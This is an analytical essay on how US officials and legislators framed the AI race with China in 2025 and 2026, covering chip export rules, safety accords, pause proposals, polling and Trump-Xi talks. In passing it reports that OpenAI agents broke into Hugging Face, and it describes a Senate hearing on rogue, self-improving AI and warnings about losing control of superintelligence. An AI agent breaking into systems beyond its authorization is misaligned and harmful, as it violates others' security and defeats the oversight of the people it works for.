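Sacks explained why he rejected the view in an August 2025 post on X, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints in full. Believers in a "rapid take-off", he wrote, had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he saw the best models scoring about the same on standard tests and companies repeatedly overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible if a take-off had begun. He also saw models specializing in different things, such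 as coding or mathematics.

He welcomed this. He argued that "winner-take-all dynamics" would be more likely to produce an Orwellian combination of corporate and state power, and that five American companies competing hard would help America win the AI race. He therefore gave up the winner-take-all view but kept the race narrative in the same post.

Sacks's evidence is good evidence against the idea that an early lead grows by itself. But AI wasn't doing most of the research in 2025, so his evidence can't show what would happen once it did. He was also mostly comparing American companies with one another. If all five drew far ahead of China, the United States might dominate even though no single company did. He added that the race was "highly dynamic" and the picture could change.

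In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Krishnan redefines winning as having most of the world use American chips, models and applications, and says that "the metric is market share". He suggests measuring it by how much text AI systems process on each country's technology, though Axios notes that this is hard to count for Chinese systems. A country can gain market share one year and lose it the next, so this definition doesn't allow for a permanent winner.

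The official documents are less consistent. The AI Action Plan, as quoted in Whelan's *Every penny of available Apple cash needed to back Irish AI development*, begins with the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. This is a milder, commercial version of the winner-take-all view, since a standard can be hard to replace once everyone has built on it. Cruz made a similar argument about values in September 2025, when he said that the values of whichever nation wins the race "will dominate AI", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*.

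That November, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI in scientific research. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reports that the order describes a race for global technological dominance and compares the task with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The commission had made the same comparison for AGI a year earlier. But the order concerns science, and making that comparison doesn't commit a president to any theory about what the first country to build AGI would gain.

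Sacks had not moderated his position on the AI race by January 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported his warning that pessimism about AI could make America lose its lead. Krishnan left the White House that June, according to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks officials' ties to business.

### Selling chips, then restricting them again

Chip policy is a better test than speeches, because a government that held the winner-take-all view would refuse to sell China advanced chips.

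The Trump administration moved in the other direction in 2025. It banned sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April but reversed the ban in July after what Buchanan and Collins, two former Biden officials, call heavy industry lobbying (*The AI Grand Bargain*, 2025). It also planned to take 15% of the revenue from Nvidia's and AMD's sales there. Amodei objected that American chips, even older ones, would help China build better models, which would compete with American models for the market share the White House wanted. Krishnan countered that the sales took revenue from Huawei and so slowed its development. Axios pointed out that the 15% charge weakened the administration's case by taking money from the companies that were supposed to outgrow Huawei.

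Few chips went to China. The administration approved the more powerful H200 in January 2026, but Beijing told its companies to wait. The licensed chips still weren't moving that September, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

In November 2026 the administration tightened the rules for overseas data centers that rent American chips to Chinese companies. The new license requirement reverses much of the Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier advice that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules, since the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sellers now generally need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk that someone will divert them.

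The same document formally rescinds Biden's Framework for AI Diffusion, which had put quotas on many countries, including those five. So the administration abolished the worldwide system but restored part of it for countries where it suspected smuggling.

Officials disagreed about the rule. In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale's guide, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this unusual phrase as a sign that the agencies were split over whether to issue the rule at all. The Bureau is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had disagreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over chip restrictions.

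The press release doesn't suggest that the tightening marks a return to the winner-take-all view. It presents the rule as closing a gap in existing restrictions and repeats the aim of promoting American technology around the world. A simpler explanation for the timing is that Nvidia was caught up in a scandal over smuggled chips and, as Morrison Foerster notes, people expected Congress to investigate the administration's handling of the problem. The H200, Nvidia's second-best type of chip, also remained on sale to licensed Chinese buyers. Bessent said on November 20 that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own, and that its chipmakers were "probably many years behind" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

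Trump's treatment of allies also fits badly with a contest for market share. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), in July the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw foreign access to the most advanced American models whenever it judged this appropriate. That power gives foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere, which works against the goal of making the world depend on American technology. The administration may have decided that the most capable models were too dangerous or too valuable to spread freely, which is closer to how Biden's officials thought about chips.

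### Biden's former officials think again

In *The AI Grand Bargain*, Buchanan and Collins argue for winning "the innovation race", a phrase from the subtitle. They want the government to provide electricity, immigrant talent and protection from spies, and AI companies to help the military and intelligence agencies in return. They warn that without such a bargain, the limits of relying on private companies could erode, and perhaps even end, American dominance.

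A lead that a country can lose through slow permits for power lines is not the irreversible lead of the winner-take-all view. Buchanan and Collins say the country quicker to use AI in hacking will probably gain a huge intelligence advantage, but they treat this as something a country has to keep working for. Their example is the tank, which Britain and France invented and Germany first mastered. Buchanan discloses that he advises Anthropic, among other companies, so he has an interest in government support for the industry.

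Sullivan moved further. In *The Tech High Ground* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he writes that Americans tend to see the competition as a race to a finish line, a framing he calls "misleading and counterproductive" because the contest "has no end date". He also criticizes an older assumption that America's lead would last and might even sustain itself. In his account, China concentrates instead on production, scale and control of essential inputs such as rare earths. He cites Ding's research on the value of spreading inventions through an economy.

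Much of this sounds like Sacks. Sullivan wants the world's digital economy to run on American technology and proposes public financing to help sell it abroad. But they disagree about chips and safety. Sullivan thinks relaxing chip controls would surrender "one of the most decisive advantages" that America and its allies have. He also argues that testing and standards would help companies and governments adopt AI faster, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust.

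Sullivan's essay is the best evidence that a leading Democrat rejects the winner-take-all view, but it is only weak evidence of a change. He never publicly endorsed the view in office, and he still defends the chip controls that critics consider its main product. His position shows that someone can support strict controls while denying that the AI race has a finish line, which is another reason not to treat the controls as proof of what their designers believed.

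In January 2026, Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had built AI systems for the government, published a more cautious essay, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They ask whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or level off for a while, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds.

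The right policy depends on how AI develops and whether China is racing. If superintelligence is coming and will be hard to copy, and China is racing, they say that "even a narrow lead could prove decisive" and the US might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. The US would also tighten chip controls as far as it could enforce them, while seeking an agreement with Beijing to avoid losing control of the technology. If AI levels off and is easy to copy, the US should concentrate on getting its systems adopted abroad, and chip controls might even do harm. Aschenbrenner's policy suits the first scenario, and Sacks's 2025 policy suits the second.

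They treat the idea that nobody could ever catch the leader as an extreme case and do not assume it as a baseline. They would have officials pick the world they think most likely, then check that their policies would not be disastrous in the others. Under this approach, the winner-take-all view is a possibility to guard against rather than the basis of a strategy.

### Calls to slow down

The biggest change in 2026 was that more people wanted AI development slowed. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and employees of the leading companies published their "Pacing the Frontier" letter. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral. A few days later Amodei published his own appeal, and Altman agreed within an hour.

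Trump had already become somewhat more cautious. In June he issued an executive order on AI security and a national security memorandum. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets these as a turn away from giving companies a free hand. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the administration's security measures alongside the repeal of Biden's rules and an order against differing state AI laws, and doesn't present them as a change in policy.

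Asked about the OpenAI incident on July 29, Trump said "We're looking at controls". He also said that he didn't want restrictions that would put America second to China, and that whoever wins with AI is "going to win" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*). By mid-September he was more dismissive, calling opposition to AI a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was celebrating, and Vance compared companies' requests for regulation to a Trojan horse.

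Even so, later that month the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump. It relies mainly on measures such as internal and external safety auditors, but leaves room for later regulation. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". This was close to Sacks's proposal that companies worried about speed should slow themselves down. The accord shows that the White House took the warnings seriously enough to respond, but did not accept that the government should make anyone slow down.

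Some Republicans went further than the president. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said that Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so the government could catch up. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into AI's "existential risk", and Senate Majority Leader John Thune worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium but wanted a summit on safety. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), the source for this paragraph, also reports that Democrats agreed the issue was urgent but disagreed about what to do.

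Bernie Sanders made the most radical proposals. In April 2026 he held a panel where American and Chinese computer scientists warned about the threat from AI. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* also lists an essay accusing the pro-AI lobby of smearing Sanders and others as stooges of China. In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law that would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. The blog thezvi reports that Casar came to fear human extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

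An American ban would be a terrible idea if China could build superintelligence soon afterward and use it to rule the world. Supporters of a ban have to believe that China would hold back too, that it couldn't build superintelligence soon without American work to copy, or that whoever built it would lose control of it. Yudkowsky believes the last of these. He and Sacks both reject the winner-take-all view, but for very different reasons. Yudkowsky expects AI to become as powerful as Aschenbrenner does, while Sacks did not expect it to become that powerful.

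Democrats were not united behind the proposal. In November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, also called for a pause and a ban, but AP found no consensus in the party even on whether federal rules should override state ones. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, though Trump can veto their bills.

### What voters say when reminded of China

Opponents of regulation have long warned that it would let China win. To test whether this warning persuades voters, pollsters remind some respondents of the risk from China before asking whether the government should act on AI. David Shor, a data analyst who works mainly with Democrats, found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action even after such a reminder. He also found that 64% of voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival and 80% expected widespread job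 losses within ten years.

An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". These results suggest that opponents of safety rules may struggle to defeat them by invoking competition with China. But voters who want government action may still want America to win, and Shor's question didn't make them choose. "Immediate government action" could mean anything from safety tests to tighter chip controls. Shor's respondents also ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance, about level with crime, even after a sharp rise in interest. Thezvi, whose author shares the fear of extinction, doubted that support for slowing AI would be as strong once voters weighed it against other concerns.

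The elections are even harder to interpret. Democrats won both chambers, and voters approved restrictions on building data centers in 38 of 41 local ballot measures. Trump had told an Ohio rally that companies turned away would go to China. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper and so not a neutral source, suggests that residents cared more about electricity bills and water. Opposing a nearby data center doesn't necessarily reflect a view about the race with China.

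### Talking to Beijing

Trump met Xi three times in 2026, and the two discussed AI. The May talks in Beijing produced no signed agreement. In September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), they agreed to set up a channel for safety matters and to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI. The term's use in official documents from late 2026 is therefore not a sign that the government believes in Bostrom's superintelligence. The November rule on renting chips, for example, refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips".

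According to Bessent, the leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that a human should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation with AI's help. He added that this was unrelated to the competition between the two countries, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes a summit of hugs and compliments days after the new chip restrictions. The departments of two men sitting beside Trump had helped draft those restrictions.

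The talks have support on the right. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, praises him for getting China to negotiate over AI that could threaten Americans. The talks show that both governments see dangers worth managing, but they are little evidence of whether either has stopped wanting to be ahead. Washington and Moscow negotiated over nuclear weapons throughout the Cold War without ending their rivalry, and Biden had reached his own AI agreement with Xi in 2024.

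### The race in hearings and campaigns

Members of both parties still say America must beat China in AI. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, Banks said the country leading in AI "will set the terms of the world's economy" and have the military advantage. Quaggin (2026) found support from both parties for keeping the lead (*US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). Representative Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, argued in July that America should do "whatever it takes" to win (*Trump sees the China threat*, 2026). In an Iowa Senate debate, the Republican Ashley Hinson said the US must not let China win the race, and the Democrat Josh Turek agreed that it should "not cede ground to China".

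In late September, after the Hugging Face incident, a Senate subcommittee on homeland security heard testimony on rogue AI. According to a viewer whose account thezvi reprints, senators of both parties wanted new legislation quickly, even if it meant slowing down. One argued that China's government would never let AI run wild, so "we're not really in a race". Another replied in effect that China doesn't value human life. The viewer was sympathetic to the witnesses and didn't name either senator. Still, the exchange is a rare case of a member of Congress questioning whether the US is in an AI race with China.

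On December 3 the Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, smuggled chips to China. Huang had not disclosed his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who, officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang told the senators he believed computers with Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally, and denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

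Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, came closer to the winner-take-all view than most officials do. "There will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", he said, and the goal was to preserve American dominance "for generations to come". He also said the race was "not simply about market share", which contradicts Krishnan's definition almost word for word. Scott did not explain why the winner would stay ahead, so the speech may be only political rhetoric. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records the opening statement of Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, who wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI and keep American technology from the Chinese military. She saw no conflict between these goals, and there is none if export controls slow China at least as much as regulation slows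 American companies.

Huang told the committee that America "must win the global AI competition" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). By winning, he meant that the world should build its AI on American technology. So a Republican who thought Nvidia had endangered the country, a Democrat who wanted AI reined in, and Huang, whom they were both attacking, all spoke of staying ahead of China or at least denying it an advantage.

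The sharpest division over chips is now between the White House and Congress. Trump called Huang twice during Huang's brief absence from Nvidia's top job, while senators of both parties threatened subpoenas and authorized one for Lutnick if he declined to appear. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, accusing Nvidia of endangering "America's lead in the AI race".

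| Actor | 2022 to 2024 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and his advisers | Out of office; promised to repeal Biden's AI order | Sacks and Krishnan reject imminent AGI and define winning as market share; chip sales to China partly resume | Trump says whoever wins AI wins; voluntary safety accord; talks with Xi; tighter limits on renting chips |
| Republican China hawks in Congress | Support chip controls | Banks proposes priority for American chip buyers | Scott says the race will have a winner; Moolenaar attacks Nvidia |
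| Biden's security officials | As large a lead as possible, for stated military reasons | Buchanan and Collins still write of a race, but one America could lose | Sullivan denies there is a finish line and keeps the chip controls |
| Mainstream Democrats in Congress | Support Biden's chip controls | Object to renewed chip sales | Warren wants AI reined in and chips kept from China |
| Sanders and Casar | Little said about a race | Sanders warns about lost jobs | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI |

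Only Sacks and Krishnan clearly argued against the winner-take-all view and then made policy on that basis. Sullivan argues against the idea that the AI race has a finish line, but he is out of office. Hardly any of the people in the table have dropped the race narrative. Sanders comes closest, but he has not persuaded most of his colleagues.

### Has faster progress revived the winner-take-all view?

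Sacks said in 2025 that the situation could change, and AI has since become much more capable. If the first country to automate AI research would keep widening its lead, officials had more reason to worry about that in 2026 than in 2025.

Some people have returned to the subject. In September, RAND published a long paper on how the US could gain a geopolitical advantage on "an uncertain path to superintelligence". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarizes the paper's advice as spending money now to keep options open. The US would pay for AI safety, learn what other countries' most advanced systems can do, develop ways to verify international agreements, and prepare its security agencies for rapid change. Like Sullivan and Feldman, the RAND researchers think a decisive lead is possible but would not bet everything on it. The paper also lists both humanity's survival and American advantage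 as goals, which leaves more room for cooperation than Aschenbrenner's plan does.

Sullivan and Feldman's questions help to explain why faster progress hasn't simply brought the old view back. Suppose an official thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 50% chance of being hard to copy. The chance of a world where an early lead could last is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If a year of rapid progress raises the first figure to 80% and the second stays the same, the combined chance rises to 40%. But if the official also sees Chinese labs keeping up and cuts the second figure to 25%, the combined chance is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20%, which is lower than at the start. These numbers are only an illustration, but in 2026 officials did see both rapid progress and Chinese labs staying about half a year behind.

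Faster progress also raised fears unrelated to China. Alexandr Wang, who bought the "AI War" advertisement in 2025 and now runs AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving". He warned that people might lose control of it and urged the whole industry to depart from its default path (Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). Wang once convinced the Pentagon of the need to beat China, but beating China wouldn't remove this danger. He hasn't given up racing, since Meta still competes to build such systems.

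In Congress, the idea that AI may soon improve itself has spread faster than the idea that one country will win permanently. Aschenbrenner's essay presents self-improvement as the reason to build such AI first. According to thezvi, the senators at the September hearing understood self-improvement and worried mainly that nobody would know how the resulting systems worked. One asked whether Congress should make self-improvement illegal.

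The administration's conduct in late 2026 is the best indication of what it believes. If it expected the next year or two to produce a permanent winner, it would probably have used its power to stop licensing H200 sales to China. Instead, it kept the licenses available even while restricting Chinese access to rented chips. Keeping them carried little risk, since Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying, and Trump may also have valued the sales as something to bargain with at the summit. Neither reason would have mattered much to a president who thought the sales might decide who ruled the world.
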